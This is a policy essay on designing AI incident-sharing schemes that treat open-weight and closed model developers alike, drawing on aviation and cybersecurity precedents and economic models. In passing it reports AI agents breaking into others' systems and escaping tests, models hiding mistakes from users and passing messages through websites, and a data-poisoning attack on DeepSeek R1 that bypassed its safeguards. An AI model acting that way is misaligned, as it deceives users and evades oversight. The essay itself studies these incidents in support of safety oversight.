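According to *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary by the technology company TinyFish, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected over a million reports without ever exposing a reporter's identity. It now receives around 100,000 a year, or about 1,900 a week, which is more than the 1,649 incidents the AI Incident Database had numbered in total by August 2026. Most ASRS reports concern small mistakes, and the promise of immunity encourages people to file them, so the volume is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is.

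An AI scheme could copy the removal of identifying details, the warning about counts and the separation between scheme and enforcer with little change. The returned slip could also be useful, because it would give a host proof that it had passed on a customer's complaint, even if the developer never responded.

Immunity would be harder to copy. One agency enforces most aviation rules and can promise not to use a report, but an AI developer may answer to California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission. Companies also risk private lawsuits, and McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that opposing lawyers may use legal discovery to obtain a company's written record of the harm its AI caused. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks this is the main reason companies don't share incidents. ASRS doesn't protect against private lawsuits either,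 though a report without names is harder to use in one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum meets one of NASA's conditions, because it has no power to punish anyone and takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only member firms can take part, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

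The Forum still had six members in June 2026, when its director named them to Congress (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Microsoft (Phi) and OpenAI (gpt-oss) have published the weights of language models. Amazon sells its main Nova models as a service, and Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. None of the six depends on open-weight models for its income. Amazon and Microsoft also host other companies' open-weight models, so they could tell the Forum about some incidents with those models.

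The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules do not exclude open-weight developers. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year, so Kimi K3.1 Pro should pass. Applicants must also publish guidelines for managing risk and have a review process that can delay a release, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Z.AI could make a reasonable case on both points, since it helped write a risk framework and held back GLM-5.3's weights until it had finished testing.

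Money and control are bigger obstacles. Members of the Frontier Model Forum must commit to funding it for at least three years. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $3 million in fiscal 2025. That money comes from members' fees, so if all six had paid equally, each would have paid about $500,000. The operating board has one representative from each member company and no seats for hosts, researchers or the public. An open-weight start-up that joined would have one vote in seven.

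Little is public about what members have shared. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* described the details of implementation and use as unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the material to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and hacking. The update shows that the channel works, but it gives no totals and does not mention open-weight models, so outsiders cannot tell how much is shared or whether any of it concerns such models.

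Open-weight developers outside the Forum miss information they could use. Tse and colleagues advise open-weight developers to learn about misuse from abuse of closed services, and Forum members exchange this kind of information. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Including Moonshot or Z.AI in that trial would be a good test of whether the Forum's neutral-looking criteria are neutral in practice.

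### SAFE and SAFA

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia helped to found, published a rival proposal, a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, hosts the alliance. According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and no vendor or part of the industry would control its findings.

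Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft invites developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to join, while government agencies could only observe. Members would report some near misses, as well as any AI system that breaks into somebody else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, and the public would get preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting, so the draft would cover most of the escapes of summer 2026.

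SAFE's approach to evidence suits open-weight models well. Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records of what an agent did. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. A hospital that runs a downloaded model as an agent also has a harness, so it can keep the same records as a closed provider.

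The doubts about SAFE concern its backers. Cybersecurity Dive points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance campaigns for open models, and its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, calls them foundational to secure AI. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, takes the same side in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. A closed developer might reasonably wonder how SAFE would judge a dispute over whose model had caused an incident. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all joined Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to fix flaws in open-source software. They are evidently willing to work through the same host on other people's software, though joining a scheme that examines their own models would be a bigger commitment.

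Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives a launch target of late 2026 or early 2027. If both bodies go ahead, supporters of open models will run one, and three developers of mostly closed models will run the other. An incident that involves both kinds of model could then get two severity ratings, and each side would have reason to distrust the other's. A shared form and a jointly appointed panel for disputed cases would reduce the problem without merging the two bodies.

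### A government operator

Governments could also run a scheme. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI.

Banks, power companies and other American industries already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) later recommended an AI-ISAC that would connect frontier developers with national security agencies, which suggests that the plan had not yet produced one. As late as July 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for a separate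 "AI Threat Fusion Center".

Banerjee and Aarne's definition of "frontier" could exclude open-weight developers without mentioning them. They mean models that match the most capable ones at a given time, and they want to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. Read strictly, this leaves out a model that is three months behind, which the Forum's 12-month definition would include. Yet one of their main examples of an attack on a model's integrity involves DeepSeek's open-weight R1. In 2025 a researcher planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and the text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so it would be unlikely to be admitted to a scheme that includes American intelligence agencies.

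The federal scheme already operating is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It handles software flaws, so a break-in at a company by an AI agent would be outside its main purpose.

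Gold Eagle also lacks ASRS's separation from enforcement. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026, when the US administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the practice as stealing. An open-weight developer would have reason to hesitate to send details of its model's faults to a department that might help punish it. A government could solve this as the FAA did, by paying for the scheme and giving the reports to an agency with no enforcement role.

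McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they have long collected security data and companies object less. He cites H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define the main incident terms and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically sensible but not quite neutral between open-weight and closed models. Many security incidents are attacks on a provider's servers, which matter less once the weights are public, while misuse of downloaded copies often involves no security breach.

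### The AI Incident Database as operator

The AI Incident Database has the most open membership, since anyone can submit a report for free. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, edits it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how staff and volunteer editors review submissions, mostly press articles, and group those about the same event. By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, sponsored it. No AI developer controls the editors, so the database passes the governance test more easily than the Forum does.

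The database has no raw reports to protect because its sources are already public. But its reliance on the press favours open-weight developers, who appear in it less often than they might. A journalist can easily identify ChatGPT, whereas a story about a scam that used an altered copy of a small open-weight model may mention only "AI". Editors at AIAAIC, a similar database, consider the volume of reports when deciding what to include, so famous products are probably overrepresented there too.

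Editors can correct some of this by adding a field for the base model and marking it "unknown" when nobody has established it. Readers could then see how many incidents might involve open-weight models. But editors cannot obtain logs from companies that won't share them. McGregor writes that the network he hoped for, in which companies and governments contributed their own records, has not formed after eight years. An independent database is therefore a good place to publish findings from other schemes, but it is a poor substitute for a body that receives confidential ones.

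### Anonymity

Removing names from reports protects a closed model much better than an open-weight one, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it against a report's description. Suppose a report describes a request that makes an unnamed model delete records in 30% of attempts, while other models do so in 1%. An outsider could confidently identify the model in 800 attempts by downloading the 40 open-weight models that might fit and trying the request 20 times on each. The faulty model has about a 96% chance of deleting records at least three times, while any given sound model has about a one in 1,000 chance.

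The outsider could send the same request to closed models, but their providers may have fixed the fault before the report appeared. If a provider has never released the model, outsiders cannot test it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model in its Astra family had written jailbreak-like instructions into 27 of its own summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Nobody outside the company can identify that model.

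Simple technical facts can also identify an open-weight model. A report on a downloadable model with 2.8 trillion weights would clearly be about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies that modify an open-weight model are somewhat harder to identify. A fault that comes from Kimi K2.5 may appear in many products built on it, so a test would identify the model family but not the company.

An operator could withhold technical details until at least five models of either kind fitted the description. Open-weight and closed models would then face the same risk of being identified, but people might learn little from the reports. Owners of downloaded copies would also be unable to tell whether they had the faulty version. Secrecy would harm users of closed models less, because the provider can protect every customer without naming the model.

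The better rule is to name models of both kinds and protect the people who report. Similarly, ASRS's public reports usually give the type of aircraft but omit the airline and crew. An AI report could name the model and version but hide the host, the deployer and the employee who reported the incident. It could also let victims decide whether to be named. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI gives this choice to organisations its agents have affected. The scheme's operator would still delay publication where attackers could exploit the details.

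Closed developers would lose an advantage under this rule, and some might share less as a result. A scheme could keep a second, confidential channel for early warnings, provided the model's name eventually becomes public. Hosts need the same protection as developers. If only one company hosts a model, naming the model also reveals the host, so the scheme's operator should ask that host before publishing.

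### Chinese developers and cross-border membership

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek. A scheme that admits only American or allied companies leaves them out, even if its rules never mention weights. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, although its published criteria do not require this. The Open Secure AI Alliance is somewhat broader. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, joined in July 2026 (The National, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026).

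The scheme would have serious reasons to be cautious about Chinese members. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. If those rules apply to AI models or the software around them, a Chinese member might have to tell its government about a flaw before anyone had fixed it. Companies would also be reluctant to tell competitors in China how to get dangerous help from their models.

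American law could also block membership. Transformer reports that the administration was considering putting Moonshot on the entity list, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting controlled technology to it. In 2019 FIRST, the global association of incident response teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei after the US put it on the same list. Published information generally falls outside these export controls, so a scheme could still send its public findings to everyone.

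A scheme can include open-weight models without admitting every developer. American hosts such as Fireworks serve Chinese models and can report incidents with them. But a foreign developer left out of the scheme has no chance to correct a mistaken report about its model. When a report names a model, the operator should therefore send the relevant part to the model's developer, whether or not it is a member, and publish the developer's reply. Moonshot, for example, would receive a description of a fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro without gaining access to reports on Claude.

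Governments have begun to ask foreign AI developers for warnings. The Straits Times reports that Singapore called on the major AI companies in October 2026 to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations there once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but set no deadline. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that includes exchanges on incident response. These arrangements are made company by company and suit providers that can trace what their models did. If a downloaded model caused harm in Singapore, its developer would probably have no details to share.

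China has also expressed interest in sharing. Wei and Heim note that its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan supports exchanging threat information and responding to emergencies globally, but they are unsure how this will work in practice. China's domestic rules for AI services impose only a national reporting duty and include no scheme that foreign developers can join.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel is between governments, so companies such as Moonshot and OpenAI do not belong to it. Either government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous event, but would first have to hear about the event from a company, host or victim.

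Nuclear power offers a precedent for sharing reports between countries. The United States, China and Russia all take part in an international reporting system for nuclear power plants, which the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. National coordinators file the reports, so a Chinese plant can contribute without joining an American industry group. A comparable AI system would let each country decide how to collect reports from its own developers and hosts, and would exchange only what the others need. The United States does not yet have the national collection this would require, since its main reporting laws are still those of individual states.

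## Whether even-handedness wins developers' trust and participation

A voluntary scheme depends on developers choosing to join and then to report incidents. They might be more willing to do both if the operator treated open-weight and closed models alike, but there is little direct evidence from AI. The argument relies mostly on economic theory, older schemes for sharing cybersecurity information, and how AI companies have behaved so far.

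### What a developer gains and risks by joining

A developer gains from a scheme when another member's report helps it find a fault in its own model or block an attack it has not yet seen. In return, it pays fees, employs people to write and read reports, and must keep the shared material secure. Each report it files also brings some risk of lawsuits, fines and bad publicity.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) names four things that may discourage developers from reporting. A report could reveal commercially sensitive details for competitors to exploit, damage the developer's reputation, or increase its legal liability. A developer may also refuse to accept these risks unless its competitors accept them too. Three of the paper's ten writers did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list probably reflects the worries of at least one large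 developer.

Kolt and colleagues expect useful reports both from developers that offer only an API and from those that publish weights. They do not ask whether the two groups face different obstacles, but the obstacles probably do differ. A closed developer has more secrets to protect, while an open-weight developer has more reason to fear blame for copies that other people altered and can do less with what it learns from the scheme. An even-handed operator would have to protect closed developers' secrets and avoid blaming open-weight developers for other people's changes.

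Developers may also be tempted to read everyone else's reports and file none. Kolt and colleagues propose preventing this with a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive it. They also suggest a bond that each developer pays before joining and gets back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. If the operator measured contributions by the number of reports, reciprocity would penalise open-weight developers, who hear about few incidents. A fairer rule would count members as contributors if they had reported the incidents they knew about or supplied something else useful, such as the results of attempts to remove their own models' safeguards.

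### Economic models of security sharing

Economists studied the temptation to read without reporting when American industries began sharing information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each spend money to prevent a breach. Firm i chooses its security spending, xᵢ, to minimise its total expected cost:

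Pᵢ(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ) × Lᵢ + xᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the firm's loss if a breach occurs, and θⱼ is the proportion of its security information that the other firm shares, from 0 to 1. Pᵢ is the chance of a breach, which falls as the firm spends more on security or receives more information, though each extra unit helps less than the one before. Gordon and colleagues assume that both firms are risk-neutral, that the loss from a breach is fixed, and that neither firm profits from the other's breach.

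The table uses invented figures for two identical firms. Each would spend 10 if it worked alone, and each unit of information it receives protects it as much as a unit of its own spending.

| What the firms share | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares anything | 10 | 10 |
| Both share half | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only B shares half | 5 | 10 |

Both firms get the same protection in every row. When both share, A spends 6.7 and receives half of B's 6.7, for a total of 10. If A stops sharing, B has to spend the full 10, so A receives 5 and needs to spend only 5. A is therefore better off breaking the agreement. B then gets nothing in return for sharing, and if it stops too, both firms are back to spending 10.

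Gordon and colleagues prove a more general version. If somebody enforces the agreement, sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost, although a firm may end up less secure because it cuts its own spending. If each firm decides for itself how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. The firms in the example are identical and face the same rules, so free-riding can make even an even-handed scheme fail.

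The proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses other members suffer, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the best amount on security. If everyone does so, the payments average out to zero. The operator would have to verify members' losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. This would be hard to do evenly for AI, because most of the harm from an incident falls on users and bystanders rather than the developer, and nobody can count the harm done by downloaded copies.

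Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by adding customers and competition. In their model, two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security and what proportion of its security information to share, and then both set their prices. The demand for firm i's product shifts by:

tᵢ − k·tⱼ + d·tⱼ·sⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ)

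Here t is investment in security and s is the proportion shared. A firm's investment attracts customers, while its competitor's investment draws some away at rate k. The term with d is the benefit a firm gets when its competitor shares, because customers have more confidence in firms that cooperate on security. The last term, g, is the cost of leaks that alarm customers. It rises with the amount the firm shares and falls with the amount its competitor shares.

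If cooperation reassures customers, each firm shares some information, and when one shares more, so does the other. Large firms share more than small ones. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, because sharing softens price competition between them. They never share everything, because the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the gain. If cooperation puts customers off, they share nothing.

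Gal-Or and Ghose's leak term, g, can be used to estimate how a biased operator would affect sharing. With invented values, their example of g becomes sᵢ² − 0.25sⱼ² − 0.25sᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is the fraction of its information that a firm shares and sⱼ is the fraction its competitor shares. Suppose investment stays fixed, d·t is 1, and customers respond half as strongly to a competitor's price as to the firm's own. If the operator is careful, both firms share 16% of their information. If it is careless with one firm's reports, doubling the direct cost of leaks from that firm's own sharing, that firm shares 8% and the other 15%. Mistreating one member therefore also reduces what the other contributes, though only slightly at these values.

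The result about competition may not apply to open-weight models. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that each firm sets its own price, but hosts set the price of using an open-weight model on their servers, so its developer gains less from softer competition. The result about size seems more relevant, because it implies that a start-up would share less than Google even in a scheme that treated them identically. Both models are theoretical, and neither was built to study an operator that favours some members.

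### Eight developers and a biased operator

A simpler invented example shows how bias could shrink a scheme. Four open-weight and four closed developers are deciding whether to join. Each member gains 1 from every other member's reports and loses 3 by taking part. Reporting also exposes each member to legal and reputational harm, a further loss of 2 if the operator treats everyone alike.

If the operator names open-weight models but not closed ones in its published reports, the harm from exposure is 5 for open-weight members and 1 for closed members.

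| Scheme | Members | Each open-weight developer nets | Each closed developer nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 8 | 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 | 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 |
| Biased, before anyone leaves | 8 | 7 − 3 − 5 = −1 | 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 |
| Biased, after the open-weight developers leave | 4 | 0 | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 |
| The same, if closed developers value each other's reports at 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 − 3 − 1 = 0.5 |

The closed developers benefit from the bias at first. But the open-weight developers lose by staying, so they leave, and each closed developer has only three other members to learn from. The closed developers then lose by staying too, so the scheme collapses.

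The scheme survives as a club of the four closed developers if they find each other's reports especially useful, at 1.5 per member, perhaps because they all run hosted services. Each would net 3.5 in an even-handed scheme with all eight developers, since it would gain 4.5 from the other closed members and 4 from the open-weight ones. An outsider who saw only four satisfied members might conclude that the scheme worked well. The Frontier Model Forum could be a club of this kind, since none of its members depends on open-weight models for income, but there is no public evidence that bias kept anyone out.

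Fairness alone does not guarantee success in this example. A member of the even-handed scheme needs five others to break even. If only four developers join at the start, each nets 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 and leaves. At least six would have to be persuaded to commit at about the same time, which is the purpose of the advance payments that Kolt and colleagues suggest.

Open-weight developers may also get less value from reports, because they cannot install fixes on downloaded copies. If they can use only 60% of what they read, each nets 4.2 − 3 − 2 = −0.8 and leaves the even-handed scheme. Members also still have a reason to free-ride if exposure comes only from filing reports, since a member that reads everything and reports nothing nets 4 instead of 2.

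### Participation in American cyber-threat sharing

Cybersecurity has a long record of who joins and leaves voluntary sharing schemes. According to DOJ OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, a review by the inspectors general of several US departments, the 2015 Act created a framework for voluntary sharing between federal agencies and outside organisations. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes technical warnings, such as signs that an attacker is probing a network, between members' computers in real time. The government needs a company's consent before it tells other federal agencies who supplied a warning.

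The department's inspector general published eight years of figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
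| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, but the number of participants is a poor guide to how much they shared. In 2021 half of them left, yet the volume fell by only 18%. In 2022 a tenth left and the volume fell by 92%, mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped contributing. The 2024 recovery depended just as much on one member, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total would have been below 2.3 million items.

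DHS OIG blamed weak recruitment by the agency in charge. The news site The Record reported that the federal agency had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. That is a problem of trust in the system's security, and it does not show that the federal agency thought the operator favoured anyone.

Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached for their views replied, all of them private organisations, and those interviewed called AIS useful and effective. Those who replied are probably more satisfied than those who left, so their answers explain little about the decline. Congress had asked the inspectors general to review sharing policies, the classification of information, agencies' use of it and barriers between agencies, but did not ask them to find out whether companies thought the scheme treated them fairly.

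Doubts about whether the information was useful may have played a part. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving its quality, even though the number of federal participants had reportedly risen by more than 15% and the number of non-federal participants by 13%. Companies may have joined, found the warnings unhelpful and left. That would fit the sequence of events, but the inspectors did not follow individual members to see why they left.

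Evidence on industries' information sharing and analysis centres is older and weaker. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 security survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after an incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified a sharing centre. The survey did not distinguish between mistrust, ignorance, laziness and cost as reasons for not reporting. Gal-Or and Ghose report uneven progress among five centres reviewed for Congress. They also report that InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private organisations, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 in February 2003. Membership was voluntary, but these figures do not show how many members shared anything.

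Gal-Or and Ghose describe one case that does concern even-handed operation. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, the government-sponsored centre to which it had been reporting flaws, claiming that CERT had passed its information to third parties, including potential competitors. If that was true, the company had done the work of finding the flaws while others got an early look at them. The case shows that a contributor can leave over how an operator handles confidential reports. But this is one company's allegation, and we can't tell from it how many others shared its view or stayed despite it.

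### Open-source projects and CVE

Open-source software projects have faced a similar decision about CVE, the international system that gives publicly known software flaws standard identifiers. An organisation can become a numbering authority and assign identifiers for flaws in its own products.

The history of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, shows why a project might join. In 2023 somebody obtained a CVE identifier for an old bug in curl without the project's involvement. The US government's vulnerability database first gave the bug a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, objected publicly that it was an ordinary bug, not a security flaw, and the database later lowered the rating sharply. The curl project became a numbering authority in January 2024, partly to gain more control over such entries. The Linux kernel project did the same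 a month later. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior maintainers, thought the CVE system was broken in many ways but wanted the kernel developers to take more responsibility for it.

Both projects joined a system they distrusted because membership gave them more say over records about their own software. Their decisions are evidence that developers value having a say, which is only one part of fair treatment. In an AI scheme, a right of reply would give developers a similar say, particularly if open-weight developers could also challenge being blamed for someone else's altered copy of their model.

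Giving developers full control over their own records would be a mistake, because a company could play down its incidents and even honest authorities count differently. As a precaution, the Linux kernel team gives a CVE identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so its total runs to thousands a year. Another project with equally flawed code might have far fewer. The projects also had several motives for joining CVE, and nobody measured whether they regarded the system as fairer afterward.

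### What AI companies disclose, and under what pressure

AI companies already disclose some incidents, mostly outside any shared scheme. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in late 2025, including three Chinese developers of open-weight models.

| Company | Main models at the time | Public reports listed on misuse of its models | Sharing with competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Eight since February 2024 | Through the Frontier Model Forum |
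| Anthropic | Closed | Two in 2025 | Through the Forum |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | One in January 2025 | Through the Forum |
| Meta | Open-weight | None on frontier models | Through the Forum |
| xAI | Closed | None | No public evidence |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Open-weight | None | None listed |

The closed developers had published more, but they weren't necessarily more willing to report. Misuse reports typically describe accounts a company has banned and campaigns it has disrupted, which it can see only on its own servers. The three Chinese companies also work under different laws and in a different market. For them, the institute listed rules that require providers to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, and these apply whether or not a company trusts them.

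Meta is the most useful comparison because it was an American company with open-weight models. It had signed the Forum's sharing agreement and published regular reports about its social media platforms, but none about misuse of its frontier models. One company can't establish a pattern, especially one as large as Meta. Z.ai, a different kind of developer, showed a small sign of openness by telling the institute that it had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular risks and could restore an earlier version of its hosted model within 12 hours.

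Outside pressure probably explains the 2026 disclosures better than trust in any scheme does. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breach victims and government evaluators. It sees a gap in the reporting laws, which were already in force in several places.

OpenAI's new disclosure process came after a series of such revelations. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story, reports that the company admitted some incidents, including the RubyGems intrusion, only after third parties had made them public. In early September Reuters revealed that company officials had known about the German wiki case and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, but promised to write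 criteria for such cases.

OpenAI published a new process for disclosing model misbehavior on 16 September, together with six reports, the earliest about an event in October 2025. Any employee can flag a possible case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to make it public. They can publish before they fully understand what happened. In some of the six cases, models hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them, or used websites or software repositories to pass messages. OpenAI warned that the reports are not a complete list and can't be used to judge how often its models misbehave.

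This is a real improvement, but we can learn little from it about trust in an independent operator because OpenAI controls the whole process, including what counts as a case and which cases to publish. OpenAI did say it hoped the framework would lead to common standards on what developers should disclose, and an incident-sharing scheme would be a natural place to agree on them.

An open-weight developer would face weaker pressure of this kind. Outsiders could connect the 2026 break-ins to OpenAI because its own agents had carried them out from its systems. If someone else had run a downloaded model, the victim might never have learned who had developed it. Kimi K3's escape became public because an outside tester had chosen the model and so knew which one had escaped.

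Open-weight developers and their allies have said more about the rules they oppose than about why they would join a scheme. The AI Alliance, for example, has objected to downstream monitoring. The backers of the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange promised equal treatment, which is reasonable evidence that they expected it to attract companies. Only actual membership, and the reasons companies gave for joining or staying out, could show whether they were right.

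Experts support incident sharing in principle. In an exercise by Gekker and colleagues, it came second in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness, which accounted for how hard each idea would be to carry out and how much others were already doing. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the ideas at a workshop, and seven more experts judged their difficulty. They assessed what would help AI security, not what would persuade a company to join a scheme. Some of the researchers worked for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, though incident sharing is not one of the recommendations most closely tied to its business.

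The resulting paper also recommends this kind of even-handedness. It advises operators to apply rules consistently, handle sensitive disclosures predictably and assure members that taking part will not bring disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risk. It also recommends measures against free-riding. But individual specialists wrote these detailed recommendations after the scoring, partly from their own experience, and the exercise did not test them.

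### Other reasons to take part

Open-weight developers might join an even-handed scheme in large numbers because of legal compulsion, safe harbours or useful feedback, rather than because it is fair. Each row of the table starts from the biased scheme in the invented example, where an open-weight member nets −1 and leaves, and changes one thing.

| Change | An open-weight member nets | Decision |
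|---|---|---|
| The operator becomes even-handed, and exposure falls from 5 to 2 | 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 | Stays |
| A safe harbour removes legal risk worth 2 | 7 − 3 − 3 = 1 | Stays |
| Better analysis makes each member's reports worth 1.3 | 9.1 − 3 − 5 = 1.1 | Stays |
| The law fines developers 4 for staying out | −1, compared with −4 outside | Stays |

All eight developers stay in the scheme in every case, so counting members could not reveal which change had kept them. Under the fine, open-weight developers stay even though they have good reason to resent the scheme.

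Legally requiring reports is the most reliable way to obtain those that a law clearly describes, but it does much less for near misses and doubtful cases, where a company can usually find a reason not to report. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could lead some developers to test less thoroughly. Because a reluctant developer might comply with every written duty and contribute nothing else, the best sign of trust would be the reports that members send voluntarily.

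Kolt and colleagues suggest copying the safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation, which limit the legal penalties for people who report in good faith. The 2015 US cybersecurity law has a version that protects companies from some lawsuits over information they share under its rules. Companies evidently valued these safeguards, since CyberScoop reported that industry groups and cybersecurity professionals were raising alarms about losing them when the law was about to expire in September 2025. But the safeguards were in force both while participation in AIS rose and while it fell by 65%, so they can't explain the decline and were not enough to prevent it.

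The design of a safe harbour can favour one kind of developer. If it covered only incidents on a developer's own service, a closed developer could report most of what it knew without fear of a lawsuit, while an open-weight developer would risk one by reporting an incident involving an altered copy of its model. The trial that GovAI proposes should include reports about downloaded copies and protect hosts as well as developers.

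Useful feedback best fits the economic models as an explanation for participation, since members in these models join for what they learn. Wei and Heim give the example of the National Performance on Dams Program, whose directory of incidents combines material from several federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. People who build dams may contribute because the directory helps them build safer ones, but they may also do so because they trust the programme or feel a professional duty. It is also hard to tell why people report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because it offers limited immunity, useful warnings and an independent operator together.

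### Separating fairness from the other explanations

To separate these explanations, a study would need five measurements for each developer, including developers that refused to join the scheme or left it.

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Actual treatment | Send the operator matched reports on open-weight and closed models, and compare how it grades and publishes them |
| Perceived treatment | Ask both kinds of developer whether the operator favours anyone |
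| Legal pressure | Record which reporting duties and safe harbours apply to the developer |
| Usefulness | Count the changes that the developer made because of other members' reports |
| Participation | Check a sample of the developer's records to see what proportion of known incidents it reported |

A scheme may be more or less even-handed than developers believe. A closed developer might distrust an impartial operator because supporters of open models founded it, and a survey of only open-weight developers would miss this. Participation should be measured as the share of known incidents that a developer reports, because an open-weight developer that reports all five of the incidents it knows about participates more fully than a closed one that reports 50 out of 500.

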